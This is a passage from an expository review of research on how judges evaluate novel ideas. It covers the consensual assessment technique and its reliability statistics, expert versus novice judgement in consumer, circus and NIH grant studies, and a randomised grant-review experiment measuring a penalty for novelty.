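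In a second experiment, Rietzschel gave 85 students the same 50 suggestions for improving teaching and asked some to select the four best and others the four most creative. Trained raters had scored the suggestions for originality from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.18. Students asked to select the best suggestions chose ones that averaged 1.96, which is less original than a random selection would be on average. Those asked to select the most creative chose ones that averaged 2.78.

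The first group noticed which suggestions were original but had other priorities when choosing. All the students also rated the suggestions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the trained raters. Students who said they had tried to choose the best ideas mostly also said they had tried to choose feasible and desirable ones, and they tended not to have looked for original ones. In a 2010 article, Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe reported that telling people to select creative or original ideas made their selections more original, but it left them less satisfied, and the chosen ideas received lower ratings for effectiveness.

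The students' usual choices are hard to call a bias, because they were choosing changes to their own department and could reasonably prefer a feasible change they wanted to an original one. An organisation that wants original ideas can apparently get more of them by explicitly asking for them, if it accepts some loss elsewhere.

In these studies, outside raters decided how original an idea was. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, looked instead at whether the idea was new to the person judging it. In two field studies and one laboratory study, people rated ideas higher when they were already familiar with them, as mere exposure theory predicts.

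### When people lean towards the new

Some experiments have found the opposite preference. In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered online experiments, with 68 recruits in each, and tracked the path of the mouse as people chose between two products, such as a carriage and a car, or a car and a self-driving car. Participants first said whether they would pick the more or the less innovative product, then moved the cursor to it. Researchers take a bend in the path towards the other product as a sign that the person was attracted to it.

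When people chose the car, their paths bent towards the self-driving car more than they bent towards the car when people chose the self-driving car. The effect was large and appeared in all four experiments. In three of them, people also chose the innovative product somewhat more often. But their paths also bent towards the carriage when they compared it with a car. Reis and colleagues conclude that a moderate departure from the present standard is attractive in either direction, which fits Mandler's account of small departures from expectation. However, the paths may have bent only because an unusual object drew people's attention, and people can find a carriage interesting without wanting to travel in one.

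Reis and colleagues cite earlier mouse-tracking experiments in which people choosing between traditional and creative ideas were drawn towards the traditional option. They suggest that their own results differed because the new things were further along: a creative idea may never work, whereas someone has already built an innovative product. They did not test this directly, for example by showing the same invention first as a sketch and then as a prototype, so it remains a guess, though a plausible one. If it is right, part of what looks like dislike of novelty is doubt about whether the thing can be made.

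The judge's role may also matter. Harvard Business Review's *Managers Reject Ideas Customers Want* (2014) describes research in which Mueller and others had managers, executives and other insiders rate product ideas for creativity, feasibility and profitability, and then asked customers how desirable the ideas were. The customers wanted the most creative ideas, not the ones that insiders considered most feasible or profitable. Unlike the customers, the insiders had to worry about whether the company could make the product and sell it at a profit.

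Novelty can also make people disagree more about an idea's value without lowering its average rating. Erman's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* describes a 2024 study in which Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot had 1,927 people rate the novelty of business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*. They then asked another 1,000 people how valuable the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches were. People disagreed more about the value of the novel ones. This would be expected if novelty makes judges' impressions noisier, although Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread for novel proposals in the grant scores they studied. Johnson told the University of Utah that people then read mixed reviews as a bad sign and withdraw their support. A new idea could therefore lose support because its reviews were mixed, even if the first judges had, on average, treated it fairly.

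### Mild novelty and low stakes

Random assignment lets these researchers say that an essay or an instruction caused a change in judgement, which is very hard to establish from a funding agency's files. But the ideas they used were rather tame. The students who rated the running shoe in advance gave it a slightly higher score for practicality (5.85 out of 7) than for novelty (5.62). Even the students whom Rietzschel told to find the most creative suggestions chose ones below the midpoint of the originality scale. Nobody in these experiments had to judge something they could barely understand, so the results don't show whether the penalty keeps growing as ideas get stranger or levels off.

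The judges in the running-shoe experiment, and in the studies by Blair and Mumford and by Rietzschel, were all undergraduates. Blair and Mumford acknowledge that experts and highly creative people may apply other standards. People are probably kinder to novelty when the stakes are low. Reis and colleagues cite consumer research in which people preferred innovative products particularly when a failure would not have serious consequences. Blair and Mumford's students in Oklahoma were advising an imaginary foundation and would have lost nothing if an odd project failed, yet they still tended to pick the safer one.

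## Panels of judges: the consensual assessment technique

In the experiments by Rietzschel and by Blair and Mumford, a separate group of raters decided which ideas counted as original, so the conclusions depend on those raters' judgment. The best-known method for collecting such ratings is the consensual assessment technique (CAT), which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. A researcher asks people who know a field to score a set of artifacts for creativity, gives them no guidance on what creativity is, and accepts the average score if the raters agree well enough.

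Amabile doubted that anyone could list the objective features that make something creative, so she defined a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is creative" (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011). *Consensual Assessment*, the paper that gives this wording, compares creativity to physical attractiveness, which people recognise and largely agree on without being able to state the criteria. The original studies took five years and involved 423 students and 125 judges, according to *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012).

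### How a panel works

A typical study begins with a task that leaves room for variety but needs little special skill. In Amabile's collage task, people receive cardboard, glue and coloured paper, and spend about 15 minutes on a design that makes them feel silly. Ten or so judges, usually artists or art students, then score the collages. Hennessey and colleagues give these rules:

1. The judges know the field well enough to have formed their own sense of what is creative in it, and they have roughly equal experience. They don't have to be creative themselves. Children and adults from many backgrounds can judge paper collages, but physics or programming calls for a much narrower group.
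2. They work alone. They do not confer, and the researcher does not train them to agree.
3. The researcher supplies no criteria. Each judge uses a personal idea of creativity.
4. They compare the artifacts with each other, not with the best work in the field. Otherwise almost everything that ordinary participants make would get the lowest score.
5. Each judge sees the artifacts in a different random order. If everyone used the same order, tiredness could lower all their scores for the last few items, and this would look like agreement.
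6. When the task is new to the technique, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check whether they are calling things creative merely because they like them or find them well made.

The researcher then calculates how consistently the judges ordered the artifacts. A reliability of 0.70 or more usually counts as acceptable, and each artifact's average score becomes its measure of creativity.

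Judges' creativity ratings of collages have usually correlated strongly with their novelty ratings and barely with their ratings of technical quality. So people do give credit for novelty when asked about creativity, as Rietzschel's students did when told to pick the most creative suggestions. But a silly collage is only mildly novel, and the judges were not asked whether they would pay for one.

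### Why large panels look reliable

The usual measure of agreement is Cronbach's alpha. It estimates how closely a panel's average scores would match those of another panel of the same size drawn from the same kind of people. It depends on how much any two judges agree and on how many judges there are.

Suppose that all the judges' scores have a variance of 1, and that any two judges correlate at $r$. A part of each score with variance $r$ is then common to all the judges, and the remaining $1 - r$ is private to each one. Averaging over $n$ judges leaves the common part alone and divides the private variance by $n$. The common share of the average's variance is

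$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/n} = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Amabile originally used and which gives nearly the same results as alpha. Solving it for $r$ gives the reliability of a single judge:

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{n - (n-1)\alpha}.$$

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) shows how much more reliable a panel can be than a single judge. In the study, 205 students each wrote a short science-fiction poem modelled on haiku, and ten published poets and 106 undergraduates rated the poems from 1 to 6. The undergraduates had a higher alpha than the poets, 0.94 against 0.83, but only because there were more of them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single judge was about 0.33 for the poets and 0.12 for the undergraduates, and a panel of ten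 undergraduates would have reached only 0.58.

Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, did the same with 203 short stories, ten writers and 106 undergraduates. Ten undergraduates would have reached 0.53 on the stories. (Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, mistakenly give that figure for the poems.)

| Judges | Alpha of the whole panel | Approximate reliability of one judge | Judges needed to reach 0.70 |
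|---|---|---|---|
| 10 poets, rating poems | 0.83 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 106 undergraduates, rating poems | 0.94 | 0.12 | 18 |
| 10 writers, rating stories | 0.92 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 106 undergraduates, rating stories | 0.93 | 0.10 | 21 |

The last column makes the 0.70 threshold look rather weak. Amabile thought that the number of judges should depend mainly on how many it takes to reach acceptable agreement, so a researcher who follows that advice can keep adding judges until the panel passes. Even if the average correlation between judges were only 0.02, a panel of 115 would pass.

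Researchers apply the technique in very different ways. Cseh and Jeffries mention one study in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs, and another in which 134 members of the public rated two mobile phones. Some researchers let the judges train together and discuss the ratings first, which breaks Amabile's rules. Others use laboratory tasks with no obvious experts. Experts also don't always agree more than novices do. Three experts who rated fashion illustrations were only as consistent as three novices. Cseh and Jeffries would keep the technique, but they want researchers to report their methods in more detail and find out which of these choices matter.

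### Judges who agree and are wrong

Validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Hennessey and colleagues hold that in this technique reliability and validity are the same by definition. If appropriate judges independently agree that something is highly creative, they argue, researchers must accept that it is. Kaufman and colleagues, however, think high agreement proves only that the scores are not random, and that expert judges could still apply the wrong standards, misunderstand the instructions or have "a biased agenda".

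Their own poetry data support them. The poets' and undergraduates' average scores correlated at only 0.22, although both panels had easily passed the 0.70 threshold. Random error can't explain the low correlation, because correcting for the unreliability of both panels raises it to just 0.24. Each group was consistent, but they were judging different things. For the short stories the correlation was 0.71, perhaps because more undergraduates read fiction than poetry.

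(The poets also gave lower scores, averaging 3.09 against 4.47. That comparison is shaky, because one poem's average from the undergraduates appears as 6.88 on a scale that stops at 6.)

In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) argue for trusting expert panels over non-expert ones, because experts decide what counts as creative in their field. They joke that non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, and ask what that would mean. This is a sensible reason to prefer poets to undergraduates as judges, but it doesn't come from the ratings, since alpha measures agreement within a panel and can't show which panel to believe.

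Haiying Long and Jue Wang reviewed 84 studies that used the technique and found that most focused on how consistent the judges were. Long worried that people have used the technique for 40 years "without much evaluation or consideration for validity" (University of Kansas, *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*, 2022). The studies rarely showed whether judges gave an artifact a high score because it was creative or because they liked it.

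Judges who share a prejudice against unfamiliar things agree with each other more. Suppose that each judge's score is the artifact's true merit, with a variance of 1, plus private error with a variance of 4. Any two judges correlate at 0.2, a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.71, and its average correlates at 0.85 with true merit. Now suppose that all ten also mark down unfamiliar artifacts by the same amount, which adds a common component with a variance of 1. For simplicity, assume that unfamiliarity is unrelated to merit. Two judges now correlate at 0.33 and the panel's reliability rises to 0.83, but its correlation with true merit falls to 0.65. Adding more judges with the same prejudice would push the reliability towards 1, but the correlation with merit would never exceed 0.71.

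An experiment Beth Hennessey published in 1994 shows that information about artists can shift a whole panel's ratings in the same direction. Undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. One group knew the artists' ages, a second received false ages that swapped the children and adults, and a third received no ages. The first two groups both gave higher creativity ratings than the third. Agreement was high in all three groups. Alpha depends on how judges order the artifacts, so a shift that affects every artifact equally does not lower it.

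Hennessey and colleagues raise the same objection about a workplace study in which two supervisors' independent ratings of the same employees' creativity correlated highly. They caution that both supervisors may have had the same bias. That caution is hard to reconcile with their own view that agreement among suitable judges amounts to validity.

### Modelling each judge

Averaging treats all judges as interchangeable, though some are stricter than others and some pay closer attention. Cseh and Jeffries refer readers to a proposal by Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme, called judge response theory, to model each judge separately. It borrows from the statistics of exams, in which each question has its own difficulty. In one common model of this type, the probability that judge $j$ gives artifact $i$ a score of $k$ or higher is

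$$P(X_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the artifact's creativity, $b_{jk}$ is the level of creativity at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of $k$ or higher, and $a_j$ is how sharply the judge's scores change with creativity. A strict judge has high values of $b$. A judge who scores almost at random has an $a$ near zero, so that judge's scores have little effect on the estimate of $\theta_i$.

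This helps when different judges rate different artifacts, because an artifact no longer scores lower just because its judges were strict. It doesn't correct for a prejudice that all the judges share. The model infers $\theta$ from what the scores have in common, so the prejudice becomes part of the estimated creativity. It may even make matters worse if nine judges mark down strange artifacts and a tenth sees their merit, because the tenth judge's scores will fit the common pattern badly and the model will probably give them less weight than a plain average would.

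Plain averaging also disadvantages artifacts that judges disagree about, as it does grant proposals that split their reviewers. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, a critique of the technique, recommends examining the spread of the ratings as well as their average. A researcher might take the top tenth of artifacts by average score and separate those with a standard deviation below 0.25 from those with one above 1. The artifacts with the widest spread will mostly have middling averages, and the paper recommends studying them in particular, because some judges may have seen something others missed.

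This takes almost no extra work, because the researcher already has the data. But judges also disagree when an artifact is merely confusing or when one of them has misread the instructions, so a wide spread is not evidence of hidden merit. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ask the judges for their reasons, which the standard procedure does not require.

The technique sometimes excludes a whole panel because its judges disagree. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Maud Hickey in which several groups rated children's musical compositions. Music teachers agreed with each other, and so did music theorists, but three composers did not, so Hickey could not use their ratings. The composers may have been poor judges of children's music, or each may have had a developed taste of their own. Requiring consensus tends to favour groups with common standards, which people who make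 original work for a living may not have.

### Scores that do not travel

Because the judges compare artifacts only with others in the same set, a score means little outside that set. Judges in the poetry study were told to place roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, so even if all 205 poems had been masterpieces, about 34 of them should have received a 1.

This is a serious limitation for a system meant to keep producing new things. A panel that scored each batch against itself would give the hundredth batch about the same average as the first, even if the artifacts had improved enormously. Kaufman and colleagues mention a partial remedy in their short-story study, which is to put a few of the same artifacts into every set, much as examiners repeat some questions to compare two versions of a test. That works as long as the judges' standards stay the same. If the newer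 artifacts change what the judges consider creative, the scores for the repeated ones will change too.

Defenders of the technique also accept that standards change over time. Hennessey and colleagues describe judgements of creativity as "bounded by time and place". Kaufman and Baer find it ironic to ask experts to judge work that may overturn the rules on which their own standing rests, and they accept that the greatest advances may have to wait for a new generation. They still consider today's experts the best judges available, because only other experts could overrule them.

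Defining "creative" as whatever current experts agree is creative may be the right policy for a prize committee, but it makes novelty bias hard to measure. Under that definition, a current panel cannot be mistaken, so a researcher can't tell from its ratings alone how often it undervalues new things. The researcher would need to compare those ratings with something else, such as a later panel's ratings or the artifact's eventual success.

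### Can anyone judge a new field?

In the 1982 paper, Amabile warned that the technique might be hard to apply to products "at the frontiers of a particular domain". Judges there may not have enough common experience to agree. Phonethibsavads, Dahn and colleagues tested this in *Consensual Assessment in the New Domain of E-Textiles* (2020), using electronic textiles, which are clothes and accessories with circuits sewn into them, such as a cycling jacket with turn signals.

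The researchers took 40 random projects from an online gallery. The raters were three pioneers of the field, four schoolteachers with about 100 hours' experience of teaching with the materials, and 19 undergraduates with none. Reliability was 0.83 for the pioneers, 0.77 for the teachers and 0.92 for the undergraduates, or 0.68 for a sample of four undergraduates. The reliability of a single rater, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula, was about 0.62 for pioneers, 0.45 for teachers and 0.37 for undergraduates. The pioneers therefore agreed much more than the poets had about poems, and even the undergraduates agreed slightly more than the poets did.

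Panels that mixed two pioneers with two teachers also did well, averaging 0.79 across the 18 possible combinations. The pioneers gave lower scores, averaging 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for each of the other groups. Phonethibsavads and colleagues call the gap between pioneers and undergraduates statistically significant, but their reported p-value is 0.075, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to assemble a panel in a young field. It is weaker evidence about Amabile's warning because, although the field was new, most of the projects were not at its frontier. Most came from workshops for families and other beginners. The pioneers had each worked with electronic textiles for more than ten years, and one had made some of the earliest modern examples, so a beginner's T-shirt with a light on it was familiar to them.

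Phonethibsavads and colleagues suggest that the judges agreed so closely because a young field is still settling its standards, so its founders work toward similar goals, and styles diverge later. If so, high agreement in a new field may partly reflect the taste of a few people who know each other's work. An outsider with a very different idea of what electronic textiles could be would have to win the approval of those same people.

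In group interviews afterwards, all three groups of judges said they had looked for originality combined with some purpose or personal meaning, and had given low scores to projects that "did not make sense" or whose purpose they could not work out from the pictures. Many of these projects were unfinished, so the low scores may have been fair. But the teachers and undergraduates admitted that they sometimes did not know what they were judging, and a written explanation could help a project considerably. One maker had put a single light on a T-shirt's picture of Florida to mark his home town. Judges tended to score it above projects that were technically just as simple, because he had explained why the light was there.

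A stricter test of Amabile's warning would have needed a panel to judge wearable computers in the mid-1990s, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were developing them. Electrical engineers and fashion designers would have been the obvious judges, and each group would have understood about half of what it was judging.

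## Studies comparing experts with novices

Researchers have found that expertise can make people judge novel things more fairly or more harshly. An electrical engineer familiar with desktop computers, for example, might more easily understand how a computer sewn into a jacket works, but might also bring the wrong expectations to it. Researchers also define experts differently, as consumers who know a type of product well, scientists whose papers resemble a proposal, or people who work in a circus. When poets and undergraduates disagreed about the same poems, their ratings couldn't show which group was right. Some studies of experts provide better evidence of accuracy because they compare judgements with what happened later.

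### Knowledge that gets in the way

Erik Dane, a management researcher, argued in 2010 that experts are prone to cognitive entrenchment, meaning that their schemas for a field become very stable. An expert's schema has more parts than a novice's and more links between them, so changing one belief means revising many others. Dane offered a theory and no new data. He did not think entrenchment was inevitable, and expected less of it in experts whose field keeps changing or who regularly focus on something outside it.

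*Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products* (Moreau, Lehmann and Markman, 2001) describes two experiments comparing experts with novices. It distinguishes continuous innovations, which improve an existing product without changing how it works, from discontinuous ones, which work in a new way. People who knew the old technology well understood continuous innovations better than novices did, saw more net benefits in them and liked them more. With discontinuous innovations, all three differences reversed. Experts appreciated those products only if they also knew about a second field that helped explain them.

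The reversal matters because experts who were simply harder to please would have rated both kinds of product lower. It could happen with cameras, for example, because most of what a film photographer knows carries over to a better film camera, but much of it is useless for understanding a digital one. Knowing about computers helps more there. But liking a new product less is not necessarily a mistake. A photographer with a darkroom and years of practice using it would lose more than a novice by switching, and might also be right that early digital pictures looked worse.

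In *“What Is It?” Categorization Flexibility and Consumers’ Responses to Really New Products*, Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001) point out that a really new product requires new knowledge structures, and that one way to build them is to borrow from familiar categories. An expert has a richer category to borrow from, but it may be the wrong one for understanding the new product.

Experts may also pay less attention. *Prior Knowledge and Complacency in New Product Learning* (Wood and Lynch, 2002) reports three studies in which people who already knew more learned less about a new product. They were able to learn more, but they took in less of the information when they first saw it. Two of the studies manipulated prior knowledge experimentally, so the result does not depend on what sort of person becomes knowledgeable. This explanation is more hopeful than entrenchment, because a reviewer who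 knows that a proposal is unusual and has a reason to read it carefully might overcome this inattention.

*Old dogs* (2008) describes five experiments by Marcus Cunha, Chris Janiszewski and Juliano Laran, the first of which had people taste cheeses with differently coloured rinds. Once people had learned that a cue predicted one outcome, they were less likely to learn that it also predicted another. A reviewer who has learned that a certain method leads to failure could have the same trouble noticing that it now leads to a different result, even when paying attention.

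### Separating knowledge from partiality

Scientists who review grants may know a proposal's subject well and also want that subject to get more money. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) separates these two influences using records from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An earlier and fuller version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers 93,558 applications between 1992 and 2005 for the R01, the agency's main research grant.

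Li first had to find out how good the rejected applications were. An R01 application requires so much preliminary work that scientists often publish the research even if they don't win the grant. Li matched each application's title to papers that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received. Some applications won funding while others with the same score did not, because the agency's institutes had different budgets. The funded and unfunded applications did about equally well on Li's measure, so the grant money was probably not inflating it.

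Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Strong scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with merit. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence because they serve four-year terms and typically make the initial assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members typically do so for one or two. The two groups look similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

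In simplified form, Li then estimated

$$\Pr(\text{funded}) = \alpha + \beta Q + \gamma R + \delta\,(R \times Q),$$

where $Q$ is the application's quality and $R$ is 1 if the applicant is close to a permanent member and 0 otherwise. If reviewers favour their own area whatever the quality of the work, close applicants get a head start, $\gamma$. If reviewers are better at judging their own area, funding follows quality more closely there, and $\delta$ is positive.

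A higher success rate for close applicants would not alone have proved bias, because better information can also raise the rate, as in the Bayesian example. Li's analysis therefore needs a measure of quality.

Reviewers turned out to be both partial and better informed. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points regardless of quality, roughly as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Every 100 extra citations raised the chance by 0.67 points for an applicant without a close permanent member and by 1.09 points for one who had such a member. (At one point the 2013 paper describes these as effects of a whole standard deviation, which is 302 citations, but its own arithmetic elsewhere shows that they are effects of 100.)

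Li then calculated what would have happened if committees had treated the close applicants like any others. About 2,500 applications would have changed places between funded and unfunded, and the funded research would have produced two to three per cent fewer citations and publications. So the committees' knowledge helped their decisions slightly more than their partiality hurt them. In the published abstract, Li writes more cautiously that the benefits "weakly dominate" the costs. The differences between committees were much larger than this net effect. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win.

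Reviewers' supposed partiality might be insight that citations fail to capture, if they recognise undervalued work in their own area and fund it despite its modest citation count. Li replies that funding would then follow citations less closely for applicants close to the reviewers' own area, but it followed them more closely. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because reviewers could be good at predicting citations and also right about some work that never gets them.

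Unprecedented work may have no close reviewer, in which case it would get neither the better-informed judgement nor the head start. Li did not test this directly, because closeness was based on the applicant's past papers, and a well-known scientist can propose something quite new.

### When experts are enthusiastic

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, obtained individual reviewers' scores for 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, whereas Li had only the committees' final scores and decisions. (They give the number of scores as both 16,636 and 6,636. The larger is more plausible, because each proposal went to at least two reviewers.) They used a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's publications, and counted the closest quarter of pairings as expert. One endocrinologist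 scored 0.93 for similarity to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes and 0.41 for one on the brain, so the same person could be an expert on one proposal and close to a novice on another.

Funded proposals that an expert scored one fifth of the scale lower went on to receive 63% fewer citations and produce 20% fewer publications. Scores from the other reviewers did not predict these outcomes. Prestige did not make up for a lack of specific knowledge. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over decisions, but their scores were no more predictive. Franzoni and colleagues could observe outcomes only for funded proposals, so they corrected for selection statistically, assuming that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals are funded but is unrelated to the proposals' quality.

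The experts' low scores were generally accurate, but their high scores had large errors. They overrated proposals in their own area, and a preference for novel research did not seem to explain this. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that the experts may have exaggerated the importance of their area or promoted it strategically, but did not test either explanation.

### Creators and managers in the circus

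Experts can also use their knowledge differently depending on their job. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) studied this among circus professionals, some of whom invent acts while others decide which acts go into a show. Berg worked with James Tanabe, a former creative director at Cirque du Soleil, and Lena Gutschank, a veteran circus artist, to collect more than 150 videos of acts from around the world.

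The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes a study by Berg of 339 professionals (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 laypeople. Each person watched ten acts drawn at random from a set of 100 and forecast what percentage of the public would like each video, share it and go to see the performance. Berg then showed the videos to 13,248 members of the public, one video each, or about 130 viewers per act if they were spread evenly. The viewers rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7 and could share the video. They could also give the performers some of a small cash bonus, and these donations served as a rough substitute for ticket sales.

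Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers did no better than laypeople overall, and did worse on one measure of accuracy, as the journal's editor, Henrich Greve, notes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*. People who did both jobs were more accurate than managers but less accurate than creators. Managers particularly undervalued acts that departed from conventional circus art, although some of these were among the audience's favourites. Other novel acts flopped, so managers who discounted novelty were sometimes right.

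Creators lost their advantage over managers when they judged their own acts, which they overrated. The advantage also shrank for creators whose poor ideas had succeeded in the past, presumably because they drew the wrong lesson from their luck.

Most of the managers had once been creators, so ignorance of the circus can't explain their results. Berg attributes the results to the managers' role. Lee (2016) explains that a creator begins with divergent thinking, searching for new combinations that might work, and only then evaluates them. A manager sees the finished idea and goes straight to evaluation, which relies on what has succeeded before. But creators who already preferred safe acts may have been more likely to become managers.

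To rule that out, Berg ran a laboratory experiment that assigned the roles at random. "Creators" invented product ideas, while "managers" described criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four other ideas by how well they would do with consumers, whose preferences Berg had already measured. The creators were significantly more likely than the managers to rank the best idea first.

This is good evidence that briefly inventing things changes how people rank ideas. It is less clear whether it makes them better judges. The best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so people who had only become fonder of novelty would have got the right answer too. Repeating the study with a poor idea as the most novel one would distinguish better judgment from a greater liking for novelty.

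Berg infers from the results that people's ability to forecast the success of new ideas probably declines, or at best stays the same, as they gain knowledge of their field. The circus data seem to support a narrower claim. The creators knew the circus well and beat the laypeople, so their knowledge didn't stop them from recognising good new acts.

### Flaws, potential and stakes

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates a judge's ability to find flaws, ability to see potential, and stake in the existing approach. Expertise most clearly helps with finding flaws. Franzoni and colleagues describe a proposal that claims to use the best method for a hard problem. A reviewer who doesn't know the method has to take the claim on trust. One who knows the method can tell whether it would work, but must also know the field to tell whether other teams have a better one. Krisch reports in *Tough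 Crowd* that the harshest critiques often come from the reviewers who know a field best, and the accuracy of experts' low scores at the Novo Nordisk Foundation suggests that such harshness is often deserved. Experts have less of an advantage with an unprecedented proposal, because there may be no rival methods to compare it with and they may count a departure from normal practice as a flaw.

Seeing potential seems to take something besides knowledge. Azoulay and Li suggest that technical experts may be better at judging whether a project is feasible, and people with industry or policy experience better at judging what it could lead to. The experts in Moreau's experiments needed expertise in a second field before they saw the benefits of a discontinuous product, and in the circus study the people who still invented acts were the ones who recognised novel hits. The last two studies cover consumer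 products and entertainment, where ordinary people can say which ones they like, but a layperson has no comparable way to recognise a promising proposal about cell signalling.

Judges with a stake in the existing approach often overrate work like their own. Li found that NIH reviewers favoured their own areas, and circus creators rated their own acts too highly. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their expertise. The two findings about grants are compatible because Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject matter, while Li looked at whether a reviewer had cited the applicant. A reviewer can know a topic well enough to see a proposal's flaws without using the applicant's work. Li's committees were also deciding who would get the money, which gives a biased reviewer more reason to argue for a favoured proposal.

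Excluding everyone with a stake would therefore also remove much of the knowledge. Berg's results suggest that companies could instead let creators vote on each other's ideas but not on their own. In science, the harm from partiality may extend beyond the applications that committees see. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that a field that looks like a club will discourage students from minorities or rural institutions. Studies of grant scores cannot measure this loss, because people who never enter the field never submit proposals.

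## Experiments with grant reviewers

Funding agencies usually send a proposal to people who work on its subject, so it is hard to tell from their records whether a low score reflects the proposal or the choice of reviewer. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* covers more than 100,000 cycles of NIH grants, for example, but the NIH chose the reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by working with a US medical school that let them assign reviewers at random.

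The school wanted research on a disease of the endocrine system, and the researchers split its grant competition into two rounds. In the first, individual scientists submitted ideas and hypotheses in proposals that averaged about six pages, and the 12 best won $2,500 each. The second offered $1 million in seed grants. The experiment used only the first round, which drew 150 proposals.

The researchers invited 180 of the school's most published scientists to act as reviewers, and 142 took part. About a third had published on the disease, another third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no connection with it. Each reviewer received a randomly assigned block of 15 proposals, which made 2,130 reviews in total, or about 14 per proposal. The process was triple-blind. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who the other reviewers were, and applicants didn't know who was reviewing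 them. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research.

The reviewers disagreed a lot. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers for 19%, so an applicant who was assigned lenient reviewers had a real advantage.

### Measuring novelty with keywords

A professional librarian assigned each proposal about 12 subject headings from the fixed vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical research, which had 26,579 headings in 2012. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of headings that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 22 million articles. Twelve headings make 66 pairs, so a proposal with 11 new pairs would have a novelty of 0.17. The most novel proposal reached 0.47.

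To measure intellectual distance, they compared a proposal's headings with those of the reviewer's own papers. Let $\mathbf{p}$ have a 1 for each heading the proposal uses and a 0 for every other heading, and let $\mathbf{r}$ count how many of the reviewer's papers use each one. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{p}|\,|\mathbf{r}|}.$$

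Suppose a proposal is about insulin and exercise, and the reviewer has written three papers on insulin and four on kidneys. Counting insulin, exercise and kidneys in that order, the vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 4), and their cosine is about 0.42. A reviewer who had written only about insulin and exercise, and equally often about each, would score 1, and one who had written about neither would score 0. A low cosine means a large distance. The researchers then converted both novelty and distance to percentile ranks.

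The novelty measure detects new combinations of old concepts. If a concept is too new to have its own library heading, the librarian has to use the nearest existing ones, and the proposal may look more ordinary than it is.

### Close experts gave lower scores

Reviewers who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. Scores were also 1.1 points higher for the most distant pairings of reviewer and proposal than for the closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was. The assignment was random, so close experts did not give lower scores simply because they had received weaker proposals.

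If the school had ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places. That is a big change, since randomly reshuffling 150 proposals would move each one by about 50 places on average. Some of it is probably noise, because a ranking based on fewer reviewers is less stable. But when Boudreau and colleagues removed some of the noise from the experts' scores, the experts' ranking of the best proposals differed even more from the larger group's. They take this as a sign that experts notice subtle differences between good proposals. They may be right, but they did not track what happened to the ideas, so the study can't show that the experts' ranking was better.

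### How large is the novelty penalty?

Scores rose with novelty at low levels and fell at high levels, an inverted U that Berlyne's theory of novelty and pleasure would predict. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the overall penalty for novelty. When the researchers fitted a straight line instead, the fitted score fell by 2.7 points out of 10 from the least to the most novel proposal.

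That figure needs a lot of caution because it comes from only 689 of the 2,130 pairs. The researchers had career data only for applicants from the university itself. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those pairs cover roughly 49 proposals, and the most novel fifth contains perhaps ten. More reviewers per proposal don't help much, since a proposal's novelty is the same for all of its reviewers.

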